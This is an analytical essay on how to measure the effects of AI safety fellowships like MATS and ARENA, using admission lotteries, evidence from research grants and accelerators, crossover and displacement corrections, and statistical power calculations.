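Some research funders already choose winners partly at random, mostly to make funding fairer and save assessors' time. The British Academy has done so since 2022 for its Small Research Grants, which offer £10,000 for projects in the humanities and social sciences. Expert academics first decide which applications meet a quality threshold, and the Academy then draws the winners from those, so assessors don't have to decide which of two good applications is slightly better.

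The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) suggested that the lottery could make award holders more diverse in ethnicity and institution. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported interim results in which many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning. Rejected applicants also seemed to accept the decision more readily. About 500 more people a year have applied since the lottery began.

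These results compare the scheme before and after the change, so they don't use the main advantage of a lottery, which is that it creates two groups of equally qualified researchers, one with a grant and one without. Following both groups would show how the grant affects their later work. The British Academy has extended the trial to 2028 to study longer-term research outcomes (*Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements*, 2025). The study could provide very useful evidence if it includes applicants who passed the threshold but lost the draw.

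*Grantmaking in the AI age*, by SmartyGrants, a company that sells software to grantmakers, lists several other examples. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lotteries for its Explorer Grants, the Volkswagen Foundation for its Experiment! grants, and the Austrian Science Fund for its 1000 Ideas program. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties. Critics worry that partial lotteries are unfair and too blunt, and could lower the quality of what gets funded. Breaking ties is the mildest version, since assessors still make every decision on which they have a clear view.

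### The argument over AI safety admissions

In the discussion of the September 2026 audit, a commenter from global health proposed that for one round, MATS choose randomly among its best applicants, then follow both those it accepted and those it rejected. Applicants would know this before applying. The commenter thought the results would also help MATS improve, for example by showing that the fellowship helps people get more jobs but not better ones, or that it keeps people from working on making AI more powerful.

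Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that MATS can't do this because mentors choose the fellows. Mentors are unpaid volunteers and harder to find than good fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the strongest applicants. MATS can't make them take anyone else, and wouldn't want to alienate them by trying.

Kidd also thinks that artificial general intelligence may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters and even slightly weaker fellows could waste top mentors' time. The most important results of a fellowship, such as new organizations and leading roles, usually take another 6 to 18 months to appear, and Kidd wasn't convinced that knowing the answer by then would change much.

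The objection about mentors is strongest if the lottery covers all applicants. Another commenter suggested drawing from the best 2n applicants for n places, because the ranking among them is probably mostly noise. Such a draw would often deny mentors their first choice. The global health commenter also thought it would feel unfair for the top-rated applicant to lose a place to chance, possibly at a critical point in their career.

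A lottery limited to applicants near the cutoff would lower the cohort's expected performance much less. For the earlier example of a program that admits 10% of applicants and whose scores correlate at 0.5 with later performance, the table shows how well the average cohort member would perform before any effect of the program, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

| How the program fills its places | Average performance of the cohort |
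|---|---|
| Admits the top 10% | 0.88 |
| Admits the top 5%, and draws the rest from the next 10% | 0.84 |
| Draws everyone from the top 20% | 0.70 |

The lottery near the cutoff lowers the average performance of those admitted by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for a draw from the whole top 20%. If scores predict performance better than assumed here, both lotteries would lower the average by more. Losing one exceptional person may barely change the average, but with the lottery near the cutoff, the program would still admit the top 5% outright.

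Mentors could also keep control over whom they work with. A mentor who can't choose between two applicants for the last place could ask MATS to toss a coin, much as the Swiss funder does with tied applications. If all 25 streams in the MATS ranking data had one such pair, a single round would produce only 25 people with a place and 25 without, so MATS would need to combine several rounds.

A lottery among applicants near the cutoff estimates the fellowship's effect only on those applicants, so it doesn't answer the long-tail objection. Measuring the effect on the strongest applicants would require a lottery that sometimes rejects them, and Kidd has the best reasons to refuse that kind of lottery.

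Kidd's point about time matters less if, as he said, MATS mainly aims to speed up careers. A follow-up after six or twelve months could detect faster career progress, though it would miss organizations that fellows start later. Kidd suggested that a panel of experts could assess fellows' research at the end of the program, which would be quicker still. These assessments could help MATS choose fellows, but they couldn't measure the effect of the fellowship, because rejected applicants wouldn't have done a project for the panel to assess.

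The auditor argued instead that the shortage of time favors studying past applicants, which wouldn't require MATS to randomize anything or weaken any cohort. That is a good reason to start with old records, but not to avoid lotteries altogether, because regression discontinuity estimates from those records would be imprecise and would depend on assumptions that a lottery doesn't need.

The commenter who suggested drawing from the best 2n applicants thought a lottery would be fair if programs explained it beforehand and admitted how little confidence they had in their rankings. Programs could also make losing less disappointing by giving the losers a certificate saying that they had qualified but hadn't won the draw. If employers valued the certificate as much as the fellowship's name, both groups would get the same boost to their resumes, and the lottery would measure only the effect of things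 like training and contacts.

Kidd's objections apply mainly to fellowships built around scarce mentors. An online course with more qualified applicants than places has no mentors who might be offended, and the Animal Advocacy Careers trial is a precedent for randomizing admission to one. But some programs, such as BlueDot's 2022 course and bootcamps that admit everyone who meets a fixed standard, have few qualified applicants beyond those they admit. To hold a lottery, they would have to turn away people they have room for or make some of them wait for a later cohort.

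## What comparisons found in research fellowships, grants and accelerators

The Graduate Applications International Network (GAIN) has run the kind of limited lottery that a mentored AI safety fellowship could use. It helps high-achieving graduates from across Africa apply to graduate programs in economics, mostly in Europe and North America. Each participant gets a mentor, and GAIN pays for admission tests and several application fees. Staff grade the applicants, admit the strongest outright, and draw lots among the other well-qualified ones for the remaining places, so GAIN gets a control group without turning away its best applicants. However, GAIN matches people with mentors, whereas MATS lets mentors choose, so GAIN's example doesn't fully answer Ryan Kidd's objection.

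### A lottery for mentoring and application fees

Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen (2026), in *Applying to International Opportunity*, compared 66 people who won the draw in the 2023–24 and 2024–25 rounds with 56 who lost. The results for programs in Europe and North America were:

| Outcome | Lost the draw | Effect of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to at least one program | 60% | +29 points |
| Received at least one offer | 28% | +29 points |
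| Received a fully funded PhD offer | 2% | +14 points |
| Enrolled in any program | 16% | +15 points |
| Enrolled in a fully funded PhD | 2% | +12 points |

Selection bias can't explain these gaps, but the groups are small. The effect on funded PhDs rests on about nine people in one group and one in the other, a split that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. For enrollment overall, the margin of error on a simple comparison is about 15 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to 30 points. All three authors have held leadership roles at GAIN and sit on its advisory board. They registered their analysis plan in advance, and none of them has managed the program since the study began.

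The program seems to have worked mainly by making applications affordable. Mentors typically recommend 15 applications, which would cost about $2,400 including tests and fees, or almost 85% of a prospective applicant's annual income. The control group submitted an average of 4.9 applications. People who won the draw submitted 3.7 more, while spending about 45% less of their own money. Their CVs, personal statements and test scores were no better than the control group's.

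Mentors may still have helped. About one in four said they had recommended their mentee somewhere, and people whose mentors gave better advice were more likely to enroll, though this is only a correlation. Everyone who won the draw got both money and a mentor, so the trial can't measure the effect of either alone.

Whether an offer came with funding made a large difference. Candidates whom GAIN had judged ready for a PhD won more funded PhD places. Those it had judged ready for a Master's won more Master's offers, but mostly without funding, and the program had no effect on how many people started a Master's. AI safety fellowships could have the same problem if their alumni become good enough to hire but nobody has the money to hire them.

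### Programs that recruit people into research

The American Economic Association has run a summer program since the 1970s to increase racial and ethnic diversity in economics. Becker, Rouse and Chen (2016), in *Can a summer make a difference?*, compared participants with applicants who didn't attend, and adjusted for differences in background. According to a summary by Adhar and colleagues, participants were 40 percentage points more likely to enroll in a PhD and 26 points more likely to finish one.

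Those effects are huge for one summer, and selection bias probably accounts for part of them. The comparison group combined rejected applicants with people who didn't attend for other reasons. Someone who decides in May that economics isn't for them may skip both the summer program and the PhD. In the earlier example of a program that admits 10% of its applicants, selection alone produced a gap of 34 points, though Becker and colleagues' adjustments should have removed some of the bias from their estimates. Even if half of the 40 points came from selection, the remaining 20 would be a large effect.

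Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness studied a longer program, in which young physicians did research at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the Vietnam War. They compared attendees with applicants who had passed a first screening but weren't selected, adjusting for recorded differences. Attendees were about twice as likely to take a research-focused job after their training, and later published more and won more grants.

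The selected physicians may still have been more interested in research than their files showed. Service at the NIH also counted as military service, so some people probably applied to avoid being sent to Vietnam. A program can change more people's career plans in a group like that than among AI safety applicants, most of whom already want to enter the field.

### Fellowships and grants for people already in research

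The effects on output are much smaller. In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied everyone who applied for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship between 1980 and 2000. Winning one led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 20% increase, which implies that similar people without a fellowship published about five.

In the NIH study, regression discontinuity gave roughly the same answer as an ordinary regression comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants. This is mildly good news for programs that can't use regression discontinuity because they never kept a usable admission score. It doesn't show that direct comparisons are generally reliable, because the NIH applicants already had doctorates and publication records, which are easier to compare than the prospects of newcomers.

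A companion study, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011), found that a standard NIH research grant of about $1.7 million also led to only one more publication, an increase of about 7% for these more established scientists. In a working paper, Jacob and Lefgren suggest that many rejected applicants found funding elsewhere. If so, the study estimates the effect of winning one particular grant when others are available, and the effect of having any funding at all could be far greater.

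Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed people who applied for early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. They compared 408 winners with 406 applicants rejected at the final stage, weighting the two groups to match on age, earlier publications and other recorded traits. Winners later received considerably more research income, but they published no more papers and were cited no more often. The estimate for publications rules out a gain of more than about 0.14 standard deviations.

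Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 rejected applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder. These were probably among the strongest of the rejected applicants, so excluding them should have made the winners look better by comparison. This makes it less likely that the study missed a large gain in publications.

Women who won were cited more often than women who lost, by 0.26 standard deviations, but men who won were not cited more often than men who lost. Stavropoulou and Viney think that maternity policies and mentoring may explain the benefit to women, and 14 of the 24 women they interviewed had taken maternity leave during their award. However, the difference between the award's estimated effects on women and men isn't statistically significant. On the study's scale, the estimated effect on citations was 0.155 for women and −0.053 for men, a difference of 0.21 with a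 standard error of 0.12.

Russian grants for young medical scientists also had no measurable benefit. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that winners' article and citation counts grew no more than those of rejected applicants. Adding data from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect, but the author attributes it to "maturation" rather than funding. Scientists who already publish a lot tend to increase their lead as their careers develop, and funders tend to pick them, so the winners would have improved faster even without the grants.

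### What rejection does to the people rejected

Rejection can change careers, and comparisons with rejected applicants include that change in the program's estimated effect. Suppose 40% of near-miss applicants would enter a field if a program didn't exist. Rejection discourages some of them and lowers this to 35%, while admission raises it to 45%. A perfectly run lottery would then show an effect of 10 percentage points. This is the right number for deciding whether to offer one more place, but half of it comes from discouraging the people who were rejected.

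Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared Dutch researchers just above and just below the threshold for an early-career grant. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, those just above it went on to collect more than twice as much funding as those just below, partly because winners had more resources to put into further applications and partly because rejected applicants stopped competing.

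*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found a similar result at the NIH, along with a much stranger one. It compared 623 near-miss applicants with 561 narrow winners, whose grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. All had applied for standard research grants between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first NIH application. The two groups didn't differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics recorded before the decision, including past publications and citations.

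Missing out raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. But the near-miss applicants who stayed did better work, at least as measured by citations. Over the next five years, they published about as many papers per person as the narrow winners, but 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. The near-miss applicants remained ahead in the five years after that.

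Dropout could produce this result even if rejection improved nobody. Suppose 100 scientists publish equally often, and hits make up 20% of the papers by half of them and 10% of the papers by the other half. The group's overall hit rate is 15%. If rejection drives away 20 of the weaker half, the hit rate among the remaining 80 rises to about 16% without any of them changing.

Rejection could also improve the scientists who stay. They might learn from the criticism, work harder, or abandon a mediocre project that five years of funding would have let them finish.

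To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues first compared the near-miss applicants who stayed with the narrow winners who stayed, and found that the near-miss applicants had not looked better before the decision. They then removed narrow winners with many papers and few hits from the data until both groups had lost the same share of people. This improved the winners' results by about as much as dropout could have improved the near-miss applicants' results, but the near-miss applicants still did better.

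A rough calculation suggests that dropout could explain much of the gap, but only under extreme assumptions, and probably not all of it. If 13% of the narrow winners had left, and they would have published as much as everyone else but without a single hit, the hit rate among the remaining winners would rise from 13.3% to 15.3%, still below 16.1%.

It is harder to tell whether rejection helped the near-miss applicants or the grant held back the narrow winners. Wang and colleagues compared the near-miss applicants with clear winners, who had scored well above the threshold and had much better records beforehand. Over the following decade, the two groups performed about equally well. The researchers take this as evidence that the near-miss applicants improved. But the clear winners also received grants, which could have held them back too if grants tie scientists to old ideas. Better evidence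 is that the narrow winners' papers didn't improve significantly in years six to ten, when most of these scientists would have been free of their original plans.

We also don't know how rejection would have helped. Near-miss applicants were slightly more likely to move into fashionable topics, but their advantage wasn't explained by that, by new collaborators or by a change of institution. The remaining explanations are things Wang and colleagues couldn't observe, such as effort and determination.

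I'd also discount the very small p-values for the hit rate comparisons (p < 0.001), because they count papers, and papers by the same person aren't independent. The regression discontinuity analysis estimated a 6.1 percentage point increase in the chance of a hit paper (p = 0.041). For the number of hit papers per scientist, p was 0.098. The improvement is plausible but much less certain than the dropout, which is well established.

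Even if both effects are real, they may roughly cancel out across the field. Suppose that 90 of every 100 narrow winners stay, compared with 78 of every 100 near-miss applicants, and that each person who stays publishes ten papers in five years. At the hit rates above, the winners would produce about 120 hit papers and the near-miss applicants about 126. An evaluator could conclude that rejection was good for science by looking only at people still in the field, or that it was bad by counting only how many remained.

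The dropout seems more likely than the improvement to carry over to AI safety. Scientists applying for these grants had years of training and usually a laboratory to go back to, whereas a software engineer turned down by a fellowship can easily remain in software engineering.

Even slight discouragement could matter a lot because fellowships reject so many people. If an offer from MATS in summer 2026 raised each person's chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points, the 126 offers would add about 25 people. If rejection lowered the chance of each of the other 2,077 applicants by just 1 point, the field would lose about 21. Nobody knows whether rejection has this effect in AI safety, and for some applicants rejection may be a useful sign that they are better suited to something else. Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants would not reveal this loss, and any discouragement near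 the cutoff would inflate the program's measured benefit.

Programs can probably reduce the harm of rejection. GAIN told people who lost its lottery that they were qualified, encouraged them to keep applying, and sent them links to other mentoring programs. An AI safety program could test whether this kind of message helps by telling a randomly chosen group of near-miss applicants how close they came. The test wouldn't use up any places or require mentors to take their second choice.

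### Accelerators and the bundle of services

Business accelerators take in batches of young companies and typically give them money, advice and introductions for a few months. They therefore resemble AI safety fellowships more closely than five-year grants do. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) examined two parts of this support at Start-Up Chile. All admitted companies got cash and shared office space, and some were then selected for entrepreneurship training as well.

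A regression discontinuity study of a business accelerator found no evidence that cash and office space improved companies' performance. Companies that also received training did significantly better. The training may have taught founders something useful, but being selected for it also signaled quality to investors, and the two effects are hard to separate.

An evaluator who had pooled all the companies would have found a smaller average effect and might have concluded that accelerators do very little. The same could happen with a fellowship whose mentors vary. If one fellow meets a senior researcher every week and another gets only a stipend and a desk, the fellowship's measured effect is an average of two quite different programs. Programs should at least record what each participant received.

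### Entry into a career and later output

The programs differ in their length and in whom they admit, so their effects aren't directly comparable, but there is a rough pattern.

| Program | Comparison | Entering or staying in the career | Later output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN mentoring and fees | Lottery | 15 points more likely to enroll | Too early to measure |
| Economics summer program | Adjusted, with applicants who didn't attend | 40 points more likely to start a PhD | Not among the outcomes above |
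| NIH research training for physicians | Adjusted, with applicants who passed a first screening | About twice as likely to take a research job | More publications and grants |
| NIH postdoctoral fellowships | Admission cutoff | Not among the outcomes above | One more paper in five years |
| NIH grants to new applicants | Admission cutoff | About 13 points more likely to stay | Fewer hits per paper among those who stayed |
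| British early-career medical awards | Weighted, with other finalists | More research income | No overall gain |

These programs seem better at getting people into research, or keeping them there, than at making researchers more productive. This is plausible because someone still deciding on a career has more room to change than someone who already publishes regularly. However, the two largest effects on entry come from studies that had to adjust for selection, and the effect in GAIN's lottery was smaller and very uncertain. Some of the pattern may therefore be due to weaker comparisons.

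Longer and more expensive programs didn't reliably have larger effects. Money helped most when people were held back by a lack of it, as with African graduates facing fees close to a year's income. It did little for scientists who could apply to another funder, or for Chilean companies that got cash without training. A fellowship stipend could likewise be decisive for someone who can't afford three months without a salary but unimportant to someone with savings. The effect of credentials is harder to measure, because they almost always come with training or money. GAIN's participants often listed the program on their CVs, which may have helped them with admissions committees.

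GAIN and the economics summer program are closest to AI safety training programs in length and participants' career stage. The physicians' program had a similar goal, turning capable people into researchers, but it gave them far more time to change direction. The NIH and British grants went to people who were already researchers, so they are better evidence about supporting established researchers than about recruiting new ones.

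Even the programs most similar to AI safety fellowships prepare people for an economics PhD, which has one main way in and a fixed application season. People can enter AI safety through several fellowships, an ordinary job application or independent work, and the number of openings has been growing, so missing one fellowship should matter less than missing a year of PhD applications. Someone planning a study of an AI safety fellowship would be optimistic to assume an effect of 15 points on entry, like GAIN's, and 5 or 10 points seems more realistic.

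## Rejected applicants who join other programs

Applicants rejected by one AI safety fellowship can usually apply to another. One applicant in South Africa applied to every open fellowship, received several rejections, and then got into MATS. A program that had rejected this person and later followed up would have found someone doing well without its help, but it would have learned little about what happens to people who attend no fellowship.

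Crossovers are rejected applicants who later attend the same program or a similar one. When there are many of them, an evaluator estimates the program's effect compared with each applicant's next best option, rather than with no program at all. Economists call the difference between these two effects substitution bias. Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000), in *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments*, studied it in a trial of classroom job training, where some people in the control group found training elsewhere and some who were given places left for something better. They argue that a poor result compared with close substitutes isn't evidence that this kind of training is useless.

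### What crossovers do to the estimate

Suppose 30% of near-miss applicants would enter AI safety without any program, and 50% would after attending one. A fellowship admits half of them by lottery. All the winners attend, and 40% of the losers join an equally good program elsewhere.

share of losers who enter the field = 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%

gap = 50% − 38% = 12 points

Attending a program raises these people's chances by 20 points, but the comparison of winners and losers shows only 12. The evaluator can recover the 20 by dividing by the difference in attendance, which is also the correction for partial take-up. All of the winners attended some program, compared with 40% of the losers, so the difference is 60 points and 12 ÷ 0.60 = 20.

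The division gives the right answer only if the other programs are as effective as this one. If they raised people's chances by only 10 points, 34% of the losers would enter the field and the gap would be 16 points. Dividing by 0.60 would then give about 27 points, more than any of the programs achieves. This is a realistic worry because the programs that rejected applicants can get into are often less intensive. SPAR, for example, is remote and part-time, pays no stipend, and took about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS. An evaluator who records only whether someone attended "a program" treats SPAR, MATS and an introductory online course as equivalent.

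The division also assumes that programs help people who would find another place as much as they help everyone else. Persistent applicants may need the least help. If a program raised the chances of the 40% who would find another place by 5 points and everyone else's by 30, the average effect would still be 20 points. But the gap between accepted and rejected applicants would be 18 points, and dividing it by 0.6 would give 30. That is correct for people who would otherwise have gone without a program, but too high for the fellowship's participants as a whole.

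Dropping crossovers from the rejected group usually makes the estimate worse, though the study of British medical awards did something similar when it excluded applicants who had won an award elsewhere. Suppose that the people who find another program would have had a 45% chance of entering the field on their own, compared with 20% for the rest, and that any program raises everyone's chance by 20 points. An evaluator who drops the crossovers compares 50% in the accepted group with 20% in the remaining rejected group and finds an effect of 30 points. Moving the crossovers into the accepted group, because they did attend a program, gives an even larger gap of 34 points. It is better to leave them in the rejected group, where the lottery put them, and report how many there were.

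The number of crossovers also grows with time. If 15% of the people still without a place get into a program every six months, the share who have crossed over rises from 15% after six months to 48% after two years. Over that period, the gap in the example would shrink from 17 points to about 10, even if the fellowship's effect on its own participants were permanent. Someone who gets in on a second attempt may have lost only six months, but MATS is trying to prevent that kind of delay.

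### When to use 12 and when to use 20

An offer is worth 12 points to an applicant who could try elsewhere if rejected. The effect of attending a fellowship, compared with attending none, is 20 points.

The value of funding more places depends on whether the other programs are full. Suppose a funder pays for 100 extra places, and 40 of the people who take them would otherwise have gone to another program. If that program has spare places, the places those 40 would have taken stay empty, so the field gains 12 people and the other program saves the cost of teaching 40. If it is full, it offers their places to the next people on its list, some of whom may in turn leave places at a third program. Once every place has been filled, 100 people who would have had no program are attending one, and the field gains about 20 people if they benefit as much as the others.

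*Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (Kline and Walters, 2016) makes a related argument about Head Start, an American preschool program. Head Start draws about a third of its children from competing preschools, many of them publicly funded, so enrolling a child in Head Start can save public money elsewhere.

Most AI safety fellowships are probably full. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a post by one such program about its own odds, says that acceptance rates below 5% are very common. With rates that low, someone good is nearly always waiting for a place. But a bootcamp that admits everyone who meets a fixed standard has nobody waiting, so its cohort is smaller when an applicant goes elsewhere. Fellowships can also grow when more good people apply. Pivotal, a research fellowship, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. An evaluator should therefore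 ask the other programs what they did when someone turned them down, instead of assuming that their number of places was fixed.

### How common crossovers are

None of the 17 programs in the September 2026 audit has published the share of its rejected applicants who later attended a program, so the available data are indirect.

In the summer 2026 MATS round, 569 of about 2,200 applicants had applied before. MATS reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants therefore made up 86 of the 188 ranked applicants, or 46%. If they received offers at the same rate as the other ranked applicants, about 58 of the 126 offers went to them. A few of those offers would have gone to former fellows, since one reader of *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. That leaves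 roughly 45 offers, more than a third of the total, for people who had applied before but never taken part.

An evaluation of earlier rounds would count most of those 45 people as rejected applicants. We can't calculate a crossover rate from them, though, because MATS asked only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they got. The 569 also don't show what share of rejected applicants try again, since nobody knows how many didn't. Applicants who were narrowly rejected seem more likely than others to reapply and to succeed, so crossovers are probably most common in the group that evaluators most want to use. MATS's analysis sensibly recommends recording which round returning applicants applied to before and whether mentors ranked them then.

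Returning applicants also differ from first-timers in ways that the application score doesn't capture. Among those who reached the mentor stage of the Empirical track, returning applicants and first-timers had nearly the same average composite score (2.51 and 2.44 on a scale from 0 to 4), but mentors ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants and 14.6% of the first-timers. The accompanying text plays down this difference, although the first rate is almost twice the second. Returning applicants may have learned more about the field, or they may always have been more determined. If they were always more determined, an evaluator who drops crossovers is removing the most determined people from the comparison group.

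Christopher Clay's dataset has more about attendance at several programs. Of the 647 people in it, 12.4% had done another fellowship before the one he was looking at, and 11.1% did one afterward. The six largest groups were:

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
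| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |

ERA seems to lead people into other fellowships, since twice as many went on to another fellowship as arrived from one. At MATS, more people arrived from another fellowship than went on to one. MATS had the most participants in common with SPAR (13 people), followed by AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA (7). Thirteen people had done both ERA and GovAI, which trains researchers in AI governance.

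The 21.5% who did more than one fellowship aren't necessarily crossovers, because Clay had no data on rejections. Someone who did ERA and then MATS may have been accepted by both on the first try. Someone who was rejected by MATS and then did only ERA is a crossover, but appears in the data with one fellowship. The true share of crossovers could therefore be higher or lower than 21.5%. Clay thinks he found a third to a half of all alumni, including 218 of the 446 that MATS claims. He also notes that people are less likely to list less prestigious programs on LinkedIn, so he has probably missed some second fellowships.

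If a fifth of ERA's alumni go on to another fellowship, some of their later success may be due to that fellowship. An evaluator shouldn't automatically subtract that share from ERA's estimated effect, because ERA may have helped the alumni get into the other fellowship.

The clearest count of crossovers comes from Leaf, a program for teenagers. After its winter 2026 courses, Leaf referred 43 graduates to Non-Trivial, a partner organization that also works with students before university. Non-Trivial had originally rejected 23 of them but accepted them after they did well at Leaf. A follow-up based on Non-Trivial's original decisions would count all 23 as rejected, even though they attended both programs. Leaf doesn't say how many people Non-Trivial rejected in total, so this count doesn't give a rate either. Leaf describes the other 20 as "counterfactual finds" because they hadn't applied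 to Non-Trivial on their own, though some of them might have done so later.

Programs encourage the applicants they reject to join other programs. Nearly half of the rejection letters from more than 20 AI safety organizations recommend BlueDot, and almost all invite people to reapply. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter, some of which suggest a course that would suit the applicant better. Horizon, which prepares people for policy careers, offers the most help. It has invited its strongest rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington, helped them with other applications and put them on lists of promising candidates. Those applicants are the obvious comparison group for Horizon's program, but the support they received amounts to a small program in itself. Evaluators should read a program's rejection letters before using the applicants it narrowly rejected as a comparison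 group.

It is hard to find out which rejected applicants joined other programs. MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants which programs and courses they had attended, but MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a bug in the form. People who said they had done a research program saw the follow-up questions about courses, and vice versa, so their detailed answers are reliable only if they ticked both boxes. Kairos, which runs SPAR, is building a database called Talent Commons through which programs could share information about participants and applicants who consent. Until something like it exists, an evaluator has to search public profiles and will miss some crossovers. If 40% of near-misses in the earlier example had crossed over but the evaluator found only 25%, dividing the 12-point gap by 0.75 instead of 0.6 would give an effect of 16 points instead of 20.

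### Jobs that someone else would have filled

Even a perfect correction for crossovers only estimates how many participants enter the field because of a program. The field gains fewer people than that if some participants displace equally good candidates.

In the example, 100 extra places led 20 more people to find AI safety jobs. If employers would have filled 15 of those jobs with equally good candidates, the field gains only five people, and each costs four times as much as the funder thinks. If the other candidates would have been somewhat worse, the field also gains from having better people in those 15 jobs. It gains further because some of the displaced candidates will take other AI safety jobs that employers would have struggled to fill.

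Displacement can distort the comparison when fellows take jobs from near-misses. Suppose there are 100 fellows and 100 near-misses, and 40 people in each group would have found AI safety jobs without the fellowship. The fellowship helps fellows win ten jobs that would otherwise have gone to near-misses. Now 50 fellows and 30 near-misses have jobs, a gap of 20 percentage points, but the fellowship raised fellows' chances by only 10 points and the field still employs 80 people from the two groups. Admitting people by lottery wouldn't fix this. The distortion should be small when candidates come from all over the world, but it could be serious in a research niche where the same few dozen people apply for the same jobs.

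The amount of displacement depends on what limits hiring. If a shortage of senior supervisors means that each organization can take only two new researchers, training more candidates mostly changes which two it hires. But the people MATS interviewed about that shortage also described extremely selective hiring, and they thought AI automation was raising the standard further. If an organization would rather leave a job empty than lower its standard, a fellowship that brings someone up to that standard adds a researcher without displacing another candidate. The same employer could be limited by supervision in some months and by a lack of qualified candidates in others.

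Displacement is probably lower in roles that few programs prepare people for. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the existing pipelines as strongly oriented toward research. Kairos and Constellation, which both run programs in the field, argue from conversations with about 30 senior leaders that generalist careers need to become more visible and easier to enter. They had an interest in that conclusion because they were announcing a residency for generalists, but others have also described shortages of operations staff and grantmakers. If they're right, a program that places 10 people in such jobs may add more to the field than one that places 20 junior researchers.

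Participants who found organizations create jobs rather than fill existing ones, so an evaluator who counts each founder as one placement will miss most of their effect. For example, the founder of Apollo Research says it wouldn't exist without MATS. But its funders might have supported something else with the money, so counting its entire staff as a net gain could overstate the program's effect.

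The auditor found only one organization that had published anything close to a measure of displacement. 80,000 Hours said that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. This is useful evidence that those candidates wouldn't have got the jobs without help, but the employers might still have hired people just as good from those they were already considering.

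### Screening candidates for employers

A commenter on the audit reasonably objected to treating displaced jobs as worthless. Hiring takes a lot of work, and a fellowship has already read the applications, set the tests and watched people do research for months. An employer who trusts the fellowship can skip some of that work. Part of what looks like selection bias when we compare applicants would then be a service to employers. The auditor agreed and added that programs might save the field a lot of searching even if they changed nobody's career.

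Alumni seem to think this service matters. In MATS's 2025 survey, they mentioned resumes, connections and references, taken together, more than twice as often as skill, though connections can be useful for more than getting hired.

Screening may not be enough to justify a fellowship by itself. Suppose a cohort has 120 fellows, 50 of them get jobs, and the fellowship's name saves employers 20 hours of staff time per hire. Employers save 1,000 hours in total, about half a year of one person's work. If each fellow spends three months on the program, the fellows together spend 30 years. The saved hours are worth more if they belong to senior researchers, who are scarce, but the fellowship's mentors are often senior researchers too, and their hours must be subtracted from the savings.

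A program could also provide much of this service without training anyone. It could give employers the names of strong applicants it narrowly rejected, if they consent, as Horizon's lists do, at almost no extra cost. Screening may also lead employers who rely on a fellowship's name to overlook people who missed out on it by chance, and sharing names would reduce this. When this happens, the gap between accepted and rejected applicants widens, but employers don't get better staff.

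Employers hold the data that would settle most of this. The auditor suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was on the final list and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. Managers who have just made a choice may exaggerate how much better it was, so the finalists' scores from before the decision would help. Employers could also look back at cases where their first choice declined. If they usually hired the runner-up, and rated that person just as highly a year later, most placements in similar jobs probably displace someone. If they readvertised or left the job empty, a program that supplies one more good candidate adds to the field.

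The auditor had seen no public test of whether AI safety is short of talent or short of jobs, and listed some figures that would help: how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them, how many people apply for each type of role, and why searches fail. To measure the value of screening, an employer could hide the names of fellowships on a random half of CVs and record how long its reviewers take and whom they interview. If reviewers take longer without the names but choose people who do equally well in later tests, the fellowships' screening has been saving them time. If the people they choose do worse, the screening has also been helping them find better candidates.

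## Small cohorts and incomplete follow-up

ARENA's eighth round started with 27 people. Suppose ARENA had picked them by lottery, none of the losers had joined another program, and an evaluator had traced everyone a year later. If 15 of the 27 winners and 11 of the 27 losers were working in AI safety, the gap would be 15 percentage points. That would be a large effect, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about 40% of the time.

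### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually detect. By convention, "usually" means 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. "Detect" means finding a gap so large that it would arise less than 5% of the time if the program did nothing. When the outcome is whether someone works in the field, a good approximation is

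minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

where p is the share of the comparison group who enter the field, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of accepted and rejected applicants. The square root is the standard error, or the typical size of the random error in the gap. The estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the 5% test, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 beyond that for this to happen 80% of the time. Together they make 2.8.

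If 40% of the comparison group enter the field, the formula gives:

| Comparison | Accepted | Rejected | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cohort the size of LASR Labs' | 15 | 15 | 50 points |
| A cohort the size of ARENA's | 30 | 30 | 35 points |
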